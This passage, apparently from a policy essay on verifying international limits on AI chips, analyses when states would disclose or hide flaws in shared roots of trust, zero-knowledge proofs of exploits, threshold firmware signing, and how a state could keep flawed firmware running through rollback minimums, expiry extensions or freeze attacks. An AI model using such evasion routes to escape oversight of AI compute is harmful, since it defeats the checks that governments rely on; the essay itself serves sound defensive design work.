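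If the national teams worked separately at first, comparing their reports might give some warning of cheating. Suppose the American team reports 12 flaws, the Chinese team reports ten, and six are on both lists. The Chinese team found half of the flaws the Americans reported, so its ten are probably about half of the total, which suggests that the device had about 20. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The overlap would also give the parties a direct estimate of *q*, at least for the flaws they report.

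The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so a team that held back the flaws that were hardest to find would make the device look safer than it was. Holding back a random half of its discoveries would only make the team look less skilled.

### Open designs and formal proofs

Another approach is to leave fewer flaws to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest having engineers from rival states design the device together and justify each choice to one another, because it would be hard to give an innocent reason for a planted weakness.

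The engineers could also use formal verification, in which they write a precise specification and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it. seL4, a small operating system kernel, has such a proof, which covers fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, so proving its firmware correct might take about as much work as designing the chip.

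Like any careful review, formal verification would leave states with fewer flaws to disclose or hide, but it would make each remaining flaw more tempting to keep secret. It could help more by reducing *w*. After engineers changed a few lines, a computer could check the revised proof, so the co-signers would need less time to look for hidden commands.

A proof covers only what is in the specification, so a state that wanted a loophole would try to get one into the specification. A proof also can't establish that the factory built the right chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reports that nobody knows how to image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably image much simpler chips made with older technology, but these are slower. Destructively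 inspecting a random sample of chips may reveal tampering on the scale that evasion requires, but it gives little protection against theft, for which one altered chip may be enough.

### Intelligence agencies as inspectors

Aarne and Petrie expect states to have their intelligence agencies look for cheating. They could watch for changes in the behaviour of a rival's AI researchers, search satellite images for unexplained buildings and try to infiltrate the rival's intelligence agencies. A flaw is worth less to a state that expects to be caught using it. If that expectation cuts *v* from 10 to 5, the threshold with an instant fix falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

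But the agencies best placed to catch a rival also collect flaws. A flaw in the shared device might let an American agency break into a Chinese data centre and check whether the chips there obey the limit. The agency could then argue that keeping the flaw secret protected the agreement. Chinese agencies could say the same about the flaws they had found, and every chip would stay vulnerable. Aarne and Petrie also suggest rewarding intelligence agencies that compromise the production process in authorised tests. An agency that succeeded would have to choose between claiming the reward and keeping a secret way into its rival's chips.

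An agency that catches a rival using a flaw may also say nothing. Harack and colleagues describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which a state that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. If American spies saw Chinese engineers using a flaw, telling the joint body could expose the spies and would end any American use of the same flaw.

Aarne and Petrie cite the precedent of agencies that have helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, identify undeclared facilities. One of their examples, Israel's operation against a Syrian reactor, is a poor precedent for prompt reporting because Israel bombed the site in September 2007 and the United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008.

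### Proving a flaw without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might use one to prove that it knows a file that makes the device accept unapproved firmware. Its rivals would learn that the attack works without getting the file.

The state would first commit to the attack file by combining it with a long random number and publishing a hash of the two. Nobody could work out the file from the hash, and the state could not later substitute another file because the hash would not match.

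To produce the proof, the disclosing state would then write a program containing the device's public firmware and a simulated processor to run it. The program would take the secret file as input, check it against the commitment, feed it to the firmware and report whether the firmware accepted unsigned code. A proof system would turn this calculation into additions and multiplications and produce a short proof that the program ran correctly. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), the other side can check such a proof in milliseconds, even if the calculation took hours. If the proof system is sound, a state without a working attack cannot produce a valid proof.

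In the last step, the state reveals the flaw in return for something. It might ask the co-signers to agree on a signing deadline and arrange a sealed inspection before it gives them any details. If these arrangements would have taken two months of a three-month window, making them first lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

Two states that each held a different flaw could also trade disclosures. In the model, each gains 10 from its own flaw and loses 40 from the other's, so both would be 30 better off if engineers could fix the two flaws at once. Neither would want to reveal its flaw first, so they could swap encrypted files, prove that the files contained working attacks, and then swap the keys. But one side might take the other's key and withhold its own. Cryptographers have shown that two parties who distrust each other cannot completely rule this out without outside help, so the states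 would probably need a neutral institution to hold both keys. A state could also exploit such trades by keeping a stock of minor flaws to exchange for serious ones.

### Proofs on real software

The security company Trail of Bits argued early on, in *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), that researchers could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they had a valid exploit without risking public disclosure. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) then used such proofs to demonstrate three already public flaws in old versions of three real programs.

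| Program | What the flaw does | Steps in the proved run | Time to run the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT (converts images for a games console) | Writes outside its assigned memory | About 5,000 | 3 min 40 s |
| FFmpeg (processes audio and video) | Writes outside its assigned memory | About 79,000 | 1 h 22 min |
| OpenSSL (the Heartbleed flaw) | Leaks private data | About 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min |

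A root of trust has much less code than OpenSSL, but hashing firmware and checking a signature can take millions of steps, so a proof might still take days on similar equipment.

The proofs of Cuéllar and colleagues reveal to the verifier which version of the program has the flaw, what kind of flaw it is and the maximum number of steps needed to trigger it. In a small device that every party has studied, these details could help the verifier find the flaw.

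*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), published by Google in March 2026, reported that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) previously estimated. Google did not want to publish the attack, so it published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that it had such a method without revealing it, and urged other researchers to do the same.

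About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a method that was supposedly better than Google's. The company had exploited mistakes in the program that Google ran inside the proof system. The fake method used nearly six million of the most resource-intensive operations, but the proof listed zero, and Google's verification code accepted it. Google corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims.

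The real method did not stay secret for long either. Two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a method that needs similar computing resources, worked out from the Google team's earlier papers. The researcher who found Google's method argues in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that such proofs have negligible benefits and that the team should simply have published. Announcing a secret attack draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find. The announcement also tells criminals and spies whom to threaten. A rival state could both search for the attack and threaten the people who know it, with far greater resources than one academic has.

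A state could also use a forged proof to bluff, claiming to hold a flaw in the shared device to win concessions or undermine trust in the agreement. Checking the program inside the proof system would not rule out such a forgery. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) warns that an error in a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can produce a valid proof about a program the developer never wrote. It also mentions a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost Payy, a cryptocurrency service, about $1.9 million. Payy's own part of the proof was correct, but the underlying proof system had a bug.

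### What is missing for hardware

To prove a hardware flaw in this way, the parties would need an exact model of the chip. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that the technique suits programs on the Ethereum blockchain because the proof system follows the same rules as the live network, so an attack that works in one will work in the other. A root of trust, however, is a physical object. A simulation can reproduce mistakes in its firmware and, with many more steps, in its published logic. It cannot reproduce the effect of a laser pulse or a sudden voltage drop unless the parties already agree on how the chip reacts, and that reaction may be what the attacker has discovered.

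Existing work on hardware addresses how to prove things about a secret circuit, whereas in a shared root of trust the circuit is public and the attack is secret. For example, *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) presents a method for proving that a secret circuit does what a public specification requires, which would let a chip designer reassure a customer without showing the design.

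For some flaws, a live demonstration could replace a mathematical proof. The rival would choose a device at random and supply a random number. The state claiming to know the flaw would take the device behind a screen and return with a signed attestation containing that number and the hash of firmware that nobody had approved. It could do this only with a working attack or a stolen key. This would also work for a laser attack, though the rival would learn how long the attack took and might guess what equipment was behind the screen.

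### Comparing secret collections

States could also find out whether their collections of secret flaws overlap without showing them to each other. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each state describe its flaws in a standard format and enter hashes of the descriptions into a joint encrypted calculation. Each state learns only which of its own flaws another state also holds. Based on tests on five servers, the paper estimates that the calculation would take about half an hour for five states with up to 500 flaws each.

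This replaces a guess about *q* with evidence. If there is a match, *q* is 1, and disclosure is better unless the fix would take more than nine months. If there is no match, a state has more reason to believe that nobody else knows of its flaw, and so more reason to keep it secret. The system would therefore tend to remove flaws that more than one state knows about and protect those known to only one.

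A state could manipulate the results by leaving out its best flaws or by entering guesses. Reinhold and colleagues warned that, in an earlier version of their system, a state could use invented entries to test what its rivals held or to make a rival think its secret had been discovered. Guessing would be easier with a shared root of trust because the descriptions include the name of the faulty function, and in an open design every name is public. With 1,000 functions and 50 types of flaw, 50,000 entries would cover every combination. The parties could limit the number of entries or require a zero-knowledge proof of a working attack with each one.

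The standard descriptions are another weakness, because two agencies might describe the same flaw differently and miss a match. Reinhold and colleagues accept this risk because they think false matches would deter states more than missed ones.

### Two processors that must agree

In the design with one guarantee processor from each bloc, a state needs a usable flaw in both processors to evade the rules. If a state with a flaw in one has a one-in-five chance of finding a matching flaw in the other, *v* falls from 10 to 2 in the one-year model. The rival faces the same difficulty, so *L* falls from 40 to 8. The ratio of *v* to *L* is still 0.25, so the second processor doesn't change the threshold. But because a state has so little to gain from secrecy, even a small reward for disclosure could change its decision.

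A flaw in one processor is still just as useful for sabotage, because an attacker who can make that processor give a wrong output can lock the chip. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, so that one faulty processor could not stop the chip. Two rival blocs would then have to find a third supplier they both trusted, and an attacker with flaws in any two processors could outvote the third.

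The second processor gives no protection if both have the same flaw. Both blocs would build to a single specification, and if it told processors to skip part of the signature check for certain files, both processors would skip it and their outputs would match. Separate teams also make similar mistakes when the specification is correct. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than if their errors had been independent. The risk of a shared flaw would be greater if both blocs used the same compiler or borrowed code from the same open-source project.

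The two processors also rely on a common mechanism to compare their outputs, and a flaw in it could defeat both. Aarne and Petrie say this mechanism would need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps made of several layers from different blocs. They think it would be acceptable for security costs to rise from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

Repairing only one processor would stop evasion with the imagined flaw, because the repaired processor would reject the oddly formatted file, the other would accept it, and the device would lock. Evasion could therefore end as soon as the faster bloc's fix was running, which shortens *w*. Until the second fix arrived, however, anyone who could send such a file to a rival's device could shut it down. Healthy chips might also lock if the repaired processor handled some legitimate file slightly differently. The parties might want to relax the comparison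 during updates, but an attacker would then need a flaw in only one processor.

### A duty to disclose

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a norm that states "should encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. In 2021 another group suggested that states adopt impartial policies for deciding how to handle flaws.

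These norms are voluntary and don't require a government to report flaws its own agencies have found. American officials could cite their equities process as evidence of compliance, and Chinese officials the two-day rule. Reinhold and colleagues think that existing international measures, such as sharing information about threats, cannot limit the stockpiling of flaws.

A treaty could go further and require each party to report any flaw in the shared device within a fixed time. This would add a penalty to the model. If a state that keeps a flaw secret has a probability *d* of being caught and then suffers a cost *C*, secrecy is better when

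*q* < (*v* − *dC*)/*L* + *we*.

With *v* = 10, *L* = 40 and an instant fix, the penalty removes the incentive for secrecy completely only if *dC* is at least 10. If the chance of being caught is 5%, *C* must be at least 200, which is five times what the state would lose if its rival exploited the flaw. Few penalties would be that severe, and the most obvious one, ending the agreement, would also hurt the states that imposed it. With two processors, *v* is only 2, so a penalty of 40 would be enough.

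A state that hides a flaw could easily have less than a 5% chance of being caught. Harack and colleagues say that verifying limits on cyber weapons may be nearly impossible, because a state can build one with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment. They also doubt that interviews with staff would reveal much when the stakes are high, since a government can employ loyal people and keep witnesses away from inspectors. To learn of a flaw that a state had found but not used, the other parties would have to rely on a defector, a spy or a leak like the one that exposed EternalBlue.

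Using the flaw creates more evidence, but that evidence may be ambiguous. If a state released an AI model that seemed too capable for the permitted amount of computing, its rivals might suspect evasion. The state could reply that it had found a more efficient way to train models.

The parties could test each other's honesty with planted flaws. A neutral laboratory would hide several in a trial version of the firmware and record which national teams reported them. If one team repeatedly missed flaws that equally skilled teams found, the others would have reason to suspect it. But the trial version would be unsafe to use on working chips, and a state that recognised it as a trial could report every flaw in it while keeping silent about flaws in the real firmware.

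Harsh penalties could also discourage late disclosure. A state that had kept a flaw secret for two years might want to report it once a new AI model made rediscovery likely, but a report could expose its earlier breach. The treaty could bar inquiries into when the state had found the flaw. That would get more flaws fixed, but it would also let a state exploit a flaw for years and then report it without penalty just before its rivals were likely to find it.

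## How many signatures an update needs and who can block it

Even a state that reports a flaw promptly can't repair its own chips alone, because the new firmware needs its rivals' signatures. Under a *k* of *n* signing threshold, a device stores the public keys of *n* co-signers and accepts an update once at least *k* of them have signed it.

### Forcing an update through and blocking one

Raising the number of required signatures, *k*, makes it harder to force through a bad update but easier to block a good one. Any *k* of the *n* co-signers can collude to force a bad update onto every device, for example one that slows down a rival's chips. The smallest group that can block a good update has *n* − *k* + 1 members, because their refusal leaves only *k* − 1 co-signers to sign it.

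If an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, *k* co-signers can force through a malicious update and *n* − *k* + 1 can block any update. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* by one means that abuse takes one more colluder and obstruction takes one fewer. The parties can improve their protection against both only by adding co-signers. To withstand *f* hostile co-signers who might try either, they need at least 2*f* + 1 in total, which is three for one hostile state and five for two. Two rival states with no other co-signers must choose between a 1-of-2 rule, which lets either force an update through, and a 2-of-2 rule, which lets either block one.

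| Rule | Co-signers needed to force a bad update | Co-signers needed to block a good update | Chance of approval within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.972 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.991 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.59 |

The last column assumes that each co-signer has a 0.9 probability of signing within a week, independently of the others. Under 2 of 2, both must sign, so the probability of approval is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under 2 of 3, the update passes if all three sign (0.729) or exactly two do (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243), for a total of 0.972. If every co-signer must sign, approval within a week becomes less likely as the group grows, falling to 0.35 with ten co-signers.

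Aarne and Petrie consider a voting system in which large states have several votes each. They say a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block an update, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass an update, but it needs *n* − *k* + 1. If there are ten votes and the threshold is seven, a state with three votes meets their condition, but the other states can still pass an update with their seven votes. To block it, the state would need a fourth vote or a threshold of eight.

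The error would matter in a negotiation, because Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on the power to block updates. Without it, the other states could write rules that throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore concentrate on agreements in which every co-signer must approve. Smaller states could share one key and vote as a bloc. A state might risk being outvoted if it worried more about another state becoming too powerful, but the United States and China would each have an obvious reason to demand a veto. If both had one, adding neutral co-signers would not stop either from blocking updates.

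### When refusals are not independent

The probabilities in the table apply when co-signers are delayed independently, for example by a slow laboratory or an official on leave. Real delays would often have a common cause, because all the co-signers inspect the same patch and a mistake in it could make them all withhold their signatures. If every delay came from such mistakes, the chance of approval would be 0.9 under every rule in the table.

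Deliberate refusals distort the numbers more. A state that is using a flaw wants to delay the patch for it but has no reason to delay other updates. Suppose nine out of ten updates are routine and the state signs 99% of those on time. The tenth fixes a flaw the state is exploiting, and it signs only 9% of such patches on time. Its overall on-time rate is exactly 90%, as in the table. But under 2 of 2, a patch for an exploited flaw has about a 9% chance of timely approval instead of 81%, even if the other party signs 99% of updates on time.

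A third co-signer solves this problem only if it decides independently. If it signs 99% of the time regardless of what the others do, the same patch has a 98% chance under 2 of 3. If it is an ally that always follows the obstructing state, the chance falls back to 9%. In a 3-of-5 arrangement where three co-signers belong to one alliance, the alliance can approve or block any update, and the other two keys have no effect. The parties would therefore have to count blocs that decide independently, and alliances may change during the life of a chip. A state might also refuse to sign a patch it doesn't object to, in order to win a concession on something else.

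### Separate signatures or one joint signature

The simplest way to enforce a threshold is for each co-signer to sign with its own key and for the device to check the signatures one by one. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call this the "trivial" scheme and note that it is widely used, for instance in Bitcoin payments that need several approvals. The signatures take up more space and take longer to check as the number of signers grows, but this would hardly matter for firmware. Five of the largest signatures Caliptra accepts would take up about 23 kilobytes. The device must count each key only once, or a single co-signer could reach the threshold by signing several times.

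A threshold signature combines the co-signers' approvals into one signature. The device stores a single public key, and each co-signer holds a share of the matching private key, which is never assembled. For a threshold of two, the private key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each co-signer knows one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine. The co-signers use their shares to compute an ordinary signature together, so a root of trust that can check one signature could accept it without new code.

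The choice of signature scheme affects what the parties can prove about each other. According to Boneh and Komlo, one family of threshold signatures hides both the signers and the threshold, while an accountable signature identifies everyone who took part. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, by Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, formally defines joint signatures that prove to any verifier which members of a group signed. Separate signatures do this automatically. If two of three co-signers forced a malicious update onto the third's chips, separate signatures would show who was responsible. If the signature hid the signers, each of the two could deny signing, though with only three parties the victim could easily work out who had signed. With five parties and a threshold of three, it might not be able to.

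Neither separate signatures nor a threshold signature can prove that a party refused. When an update passes under a 2-of-3 rule, the co-signer who didn't sign may have objected, or the other two may have been quicker. Separate signatures are more useful when an update fails, because the parties can publish the ones they have collected to show whose are missing. A threshold signature usually requires the co-signers' computers to exchange messages, so a state could join the session, send faulty data and blame a technical problem.

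*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a protocol that can identify which party caused a fault during preparation. The paper leaves the same task for faults during signing to later work.

Boneh and Komlo also propose a compromise in which outsiders learn nothing about the signers but anyone with a secret tracing key can identify them. This might help a small state that wanted to approve a patch against the wishes of a powerful neighbour. But whoever assembles the signature also learns who signed, and rival states would have to agree on who should assemble it and who should hold the tracing key.

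Signatures that resist quantum computers are harder to produce jointly. The schemes Caliptra supports for this include ML-DSA, a US standard. An ML-DSA signer produces candidate signatures and discards any that might leak information about the key. Parties that each hold only a share of the key need extra rounds of messages to make this check together. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that one earlier method produces standard signatures but in practice works only for thresholds of up to six. Another allows any threshold but produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, which ordinary devices would not accept. An agreement with two to five co-signers could work within the limit of six.

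Kao and Chang reduce the signing to one or two rounds for any number of parties, and any standard device can check the result. But their two-round version requires *n* to be at least 2*k* − 1, which permits 2 of 3 and 3 of 5 but rules out 2 of 2 and 5 of 5, the unanimous rules that major states would probably demand. The one-round version allows any threshold but relies on a trusted enclave, a protected processor that gives the rivals one more device to distrust. Its security analysis also omits the case in which all the signers but one collude, which between two states means a single hostile co-signer.

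Both versions require the parties to replace the key after about 16,000 signatures, a limit that weekly updates would take more than 300 years to reach. Separate signatures still seem better for rival states because they work with any threshold, need no joint calculation and leave clearer evidence.

### Caliptra's vendor and owner signatures

In Caliptra, the vendor and the owner both sign the same header, a short block of data that includes the firmware's security version number and a hash that covers all its code. Each signs it twice, once with conventional elliptic-curve cryptography and once with a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance specifies that the ROM checks all four signatures and rejects the firmware if any is wrong.

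Every chip requires the vendor's signature once it has left the "unprovisioned" stage, in which its fuses are still blank. The ROM hashes the vendor's list of keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses. It also checks that the vendor has not revoked the key in use.

Requiring the owner's signature doesn't always stop the vendor from approving firmware alone. Caliptra reads the owner's public key from the firmware file during a cold boot. According to CHIPS Alliance, the chip requires a particular owner's key only if its fuses contain a hash of that key, and chip makers may leave these fuses out. Without the hash, the rule is not a true 2 of 2, because the vendor could create a new key pair and sign as both vendor and owner. Outsiders could still discover the substitution, because Caliptra's attestation identifies the owner key that the chip accepted.

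Caliptra can also install a patch while the machine is running, under stricter conditions. The update fails if the owner's keys, or the vendor key in use, have changed since the last cold start. It also fails if the patch alters the first layer of updatable firmware, so fixing a flaw in that layer requires a restart. A joint body that needed to replace a stolen signing key and repair a flaw at the same time would have to restart the chips, which could interrupt training runs across a country.

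Caliptra's arrangement would need changes to suit a treaty. The rival states could hold the vendor's key jointly, and each could act as the owner of its own chips. A state could then block hostile updates by withholding the owner's signature. But it could also block a repair that all its rivals had approved and installed, and keep using the flaw to evade the rules. The other states would need some way to penalise the refusal, such as rejecting attestations from the old firmware.

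### Decisions other than approving the firmware

A repair involves several decisions besides whether to sign the new firmware. Each may need its own signatures, and each goes wrong in a different way if one party can block it or make it alone.

| Decision | If one party can block it | If one party can make it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve new firmware | Known flaws stay open | It can install a hidden command |
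| Raise the anti-rollback counter | Devices still accept flawed firmware | It can make devices reject all existing firmware |
| Revoke a signing key | A thief can keep using a stolen key | It can cancel a rival's key |
| Publish the firmware values that attestation accepts | Flawed firmware still counts as compliant | It can declare a rival's chips non-compliant |
| Replace a co-signer's key | A lost key may never be replaced | It can substitute a key that it controls |
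| Extend the lifetime of existing firmware | Devices may lock before the parties agree on an update | It can keep flawed firmware running |

Raising the counter is dangerous because nobody can lower it. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* warns that if a release raises the minimum version by mistake, the only fix is a new release with a number at least that high. Under joint signing, the co-signers would have to approve that release too. A state that raised the minimum too far without its rivals noticing could then refuse to sign the only firmware their chips would accept. The counter can also run out. Each increase uses at least one fuse, so a counter with 32 fuses can rise at most 32 times, which is too few to raise it for every minor update.

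Unlike the other decisions, the choice of which firmware values to accept doesn't require a common list. CHIPS Alliance describes a verifier that compares a chip's measurements with known good values and rejects the attestation if they don't match. Each state could keep its own list of these values and remove a flawed version the day it learned of the flaw. Its rivals might dispute the removal but could not veto it. A state could also use this freedom to accuse a rival of cheating over a trivial bug. The states would need a common list if their chips had to check one another automatically.

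Replacing a co-signer's key may require the consent of the party that is leaving. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes three keys held by a chip's owner: one for signing code, one for unlocking the chip for transfer, and one for endorsing the next owner. The chip's creator can also endorse a new owner, but it cannot unlock a chip that already has an owner. An owner who refuses to unlock the chip therefore keeps control of it. The old owner's keys stay on the chip until the new owner's software has started successfully, in case the transfer fails.

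Groups can replace keys using a rule from The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates. A new list of the most important keys must be signed by enough old keys to meet the old threshold and enough new keys to meet the new one. If two of three signatures are required, two co-signers could use this rule to expel the third, but if there are only two signers and both must sign, a state would have to sign its own removal. If that state had lost its key in a fire, nobody could sign updates or replace the key. Every unanimous arrangement therefore needs backup keys, although each backup is another key that could be stolen.

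Threshold signatures let the parties change who co-signs updates without changing anything on the devices. The parties can divide the same private key into new shares and give them to the new group. But if enough of the former co-signers kept their old shares, they could continue to sign valid firmware, and nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of its share.

### Signing a patch while keeping the flawed version

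Because these decisions are separate, a state can publicly approve a repair and still keep its own chips able to run the flawed firmware. The easiest way is through the anti-rollback counter. CHIPS Alliance lets many firmware components carry two numbers, the version's own security number and the minimum that devices should accept from then on. In its example, a release has the number 10 and a minimum of 7, so a device that installs it can later go back to version 7, 8 or 9.

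Suppose that version 9 contains the imagined flaw in the signature check and version 10 repairs it. A state that wants to keep using the flaw could agree to sign version 10 on condition that the minimum allowed version stays at 7, which would let it load version 9 whenever it wanted. It could argue that the repair was rushed and that data centres must be able to go back if it fails. The argument would be respectable, since CHIPS Alliance describes the ability to return to an earlier version as critical for large cloud companies.

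For Caliptra's own core firmware, the minimum security number the device accepts rises automatically with the number of each new release. A state could still insist that the repaired release keep the flawed one's number, and the device would then treat the two as equally new. The number is part of the data that every co-signer signs, so the others would know what they had agreed to. They could set a date for a further release that raised the minimum, but the state could refuse to sign that release.

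Attestation would reveal the old version only if the rivals requested it at the right time. Caliptra records every firmware version that has run since the last cold start, and later versions can't erase the record. A state could run the flawed version for a week, cold-start its chips with the repaired one and produce a clean attestation. Its rivals could make this difficult by demanding attestations at unpredictable times and treating a late answer as a violation.

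Aarne and Petrie describe another method, which uses the expiry date on firmware. In their basic design, extending the life of the current version takes fewer signatures than approving a new one. If an extension needs only one signature, a state could sign the new update with everyone else and secretly sign an extension for the old version. Chips in some of its data centres would then run the old firmware with no indication that a newer version existed. Attestation would help, but the state could claim that those chips had been lost in transit.

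As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each co-signer's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. The numbering can catch a conflict between an update and an extension only if at least one co-signer signs both. If an update needs signatures from *k* of the *n* co-signers and an extension needs *m*, this overlap is guaranteed only when *k* + *m* is greater than *n*.

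If an update needs every state's signature, an extension with one signature meets the condition that the two share a signer. If updates need 3 of 5 signatures and extensions need 2 of 5, the condition fails, because the two states that did not sign the update could extend the old version by themselves. Requiring three signatures for an extension would close the gap. The same rule applies to two competing updates. If an update needs only 1 of 2 signatures, each state could sign its own version of the firmware and neither processor would detect a conflict.

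### Separate roles and freeze attacks

The parties can set different thresholds for different decisions. The Update Framework divides authority among four main roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The root role specifies which keys the other roles may use. The targets role approves the files that devices may install. The snapshot role lists which versions of these approvals belong together, so that an attacker cannot mix old and new ones. The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest snapshot. The root keys should stay offline because losing control of them would be disastrous, but a computer that signs automatically can hold the timestamp key because a thief could do little with it alone. Secure Boot on PCs also gives different powers to different keys.

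The timestamp is meant to reveal a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending a device old update information to hide newer versions. The signatures on the old information are genuine, so checking them does not expose the attack. The Update Framework's *Security* says that trust should expire if nobody renews it, so every signed statement has an expiry date. A device that finds only expired statements stops the update process and reports a possible freeze attack. Someone who controls the server that distributes updates can still freeze devices without stealing any root keys, but only until the current information expires.

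In a jointly governed system, a co-signer whose signature is required can cause the same result without attacking a server. If it withholds that signature, no valid newer version exists and every device stays on the old software. Expiry dates make the delay detectable, but devices still can't install the update without the missing signature.

A state can also block a fully signed update from reaching its own chips, because it controls the networks and the staff in its data centres. The Update Framework is designed for users who want updates, and it leaves each application to decide how to respond to a warning. An owner evading the rules would ignore the warning, so the guarantee processor would have to respond by itself, for example by locking the AI chip when its update information expires.

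Short expiry dates would limit how long this kind of freeze lasts. If firmware expires after three months and a repair appears at a random moment in that period, the old version would remain valid for another six and a half weeks on average, and for almost three months at worst. If the device also needed a fresh timestamp every week, the average would fall to three and a half days.

The parties would then have to agree on how many signatures each timestamp needs. If one were enough, a state could sign a timestamp for its own chips every week that listed the flawed version as the latest. If every co-signer had to sign, any of them could stop all the AI chips in the world within a week by withholding its signature. A 2-of-3 rule avoids both problems if the third co-signer is independent of the two rivals and both trust it with the power to side with either of them.

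## Two systems in which one party's consent was needed

Rival governments have never had to co-sign firmware, so nobody knows how often they would withhold a signature. The nearest evidence comes from two civilian systems in which a change needed the consent of a party that had not asked for it. In the renewal of Secure Boot certificates, which became urgent in 2026, PC makers had to approve a new Microsoft key before their machines would accept it. Until 2016, the US Commerce Department had to authorise every change to the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr.

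### Who controls what in a PC

Secure Boot checks the software that a PC runs before its operating system starts. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes the two kinds of key and the two lists that govern the check:

- The platform key usually belongs to the PC's maker. It determines who may hold an exchange key.
- An exchange key lets its holder change the two lists. Microsoft has one on every Windows PC, and the maker may have another.
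- The allowed list contains the certificates of parties whose boot programs the PC may run.
- The revoked list identifies boot programs that the PC must refuse, even if their signatures are valid.

Microsoft can usually act alone. When it learns of a dangerous boot program, it signs an addition to the revoked list with its exchange key, and PCs from every maker accept the addition. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, from the documentation for the Linux firmware updater fwupd, reports that fwupd users have installed such additions more than ten million times, with a success rate above 99%.

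Replacing the exchange key is harder. A PC accepts a new one only if it is signed with the PC's platform key, and each maker has its own platform keys. According to an answer on Microsoft's forum, Microsoft therefore asked the makers to sign its new key and send it back, so that it could distribute the signed copies with Windows updates. In December 2025, a forum contributor quoted Microsoft guidance requiring all makers to do this. A maker that didn't reply blocked the change only on its own PCs.

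### From the 2023 certificates to the 2026 expiries

The original certificates dated from 2011, and Microsoft issued replacements in 2023.

| 2011 certificate | What it signs | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exchange key | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists | June 24, 2026 |
| Third-party certificate | Boot programs for Linux and other systems, and firmware on add-in cards | June 27, 2026 |
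| Windows certificate | The Windows boot program | October 19, 2026 |

The third-party and Windows certificates belong on the allowed list, so Microsoft could use its old exchange key to add their replacements. Only the new exchange key needed the makers' signatures.

Windows updates contained the new certificates from May 2025 but did not install them automatically, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025). The first batch of PCs for automatic installation came in January 2026, according to Microsoft's *Updates and announcements* (2026). Microsoft had sorted PCs into groups by maker, motherboard, firmware version and other details (Microsoft, 2025). A group qualified for automatic installation only after enough of its PCs had updated successfully and none had failed.

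In a discussion described in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025), the developer Gerd Hoffman pointed out that nobody had ever replaced an exchange key before, so makers might have got the process wrong. In February 2026, with four months left, a Microsoft employee wrote on the company's forum that it was still working with makers to collect as many signed keys as possible. PCs that lacked one would keep trying until it arrived.

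Microsoft publishes a list of the platform keys for which it has received signatures, but one maker may use several keys, so the list doesn't directly give the number of makers that signed or the share of PCs they cover. A reader who commented on Edge's article in July 2025 had looked at the collection and thought that nearly all the major makers had taken part. Microsoft (2026) said in June that the full set of certificates installed automatically on "the vast majority" of PCs.

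In the discussion Edge described, Richard Hughes, who maintains the service that delivers firmware updates to Linux users, said about 98% of exchange-key updates and 99% of allowed-list updates were succeeding. These rates probably leave out PCs whose makers had not signed, because there was no update to send them.

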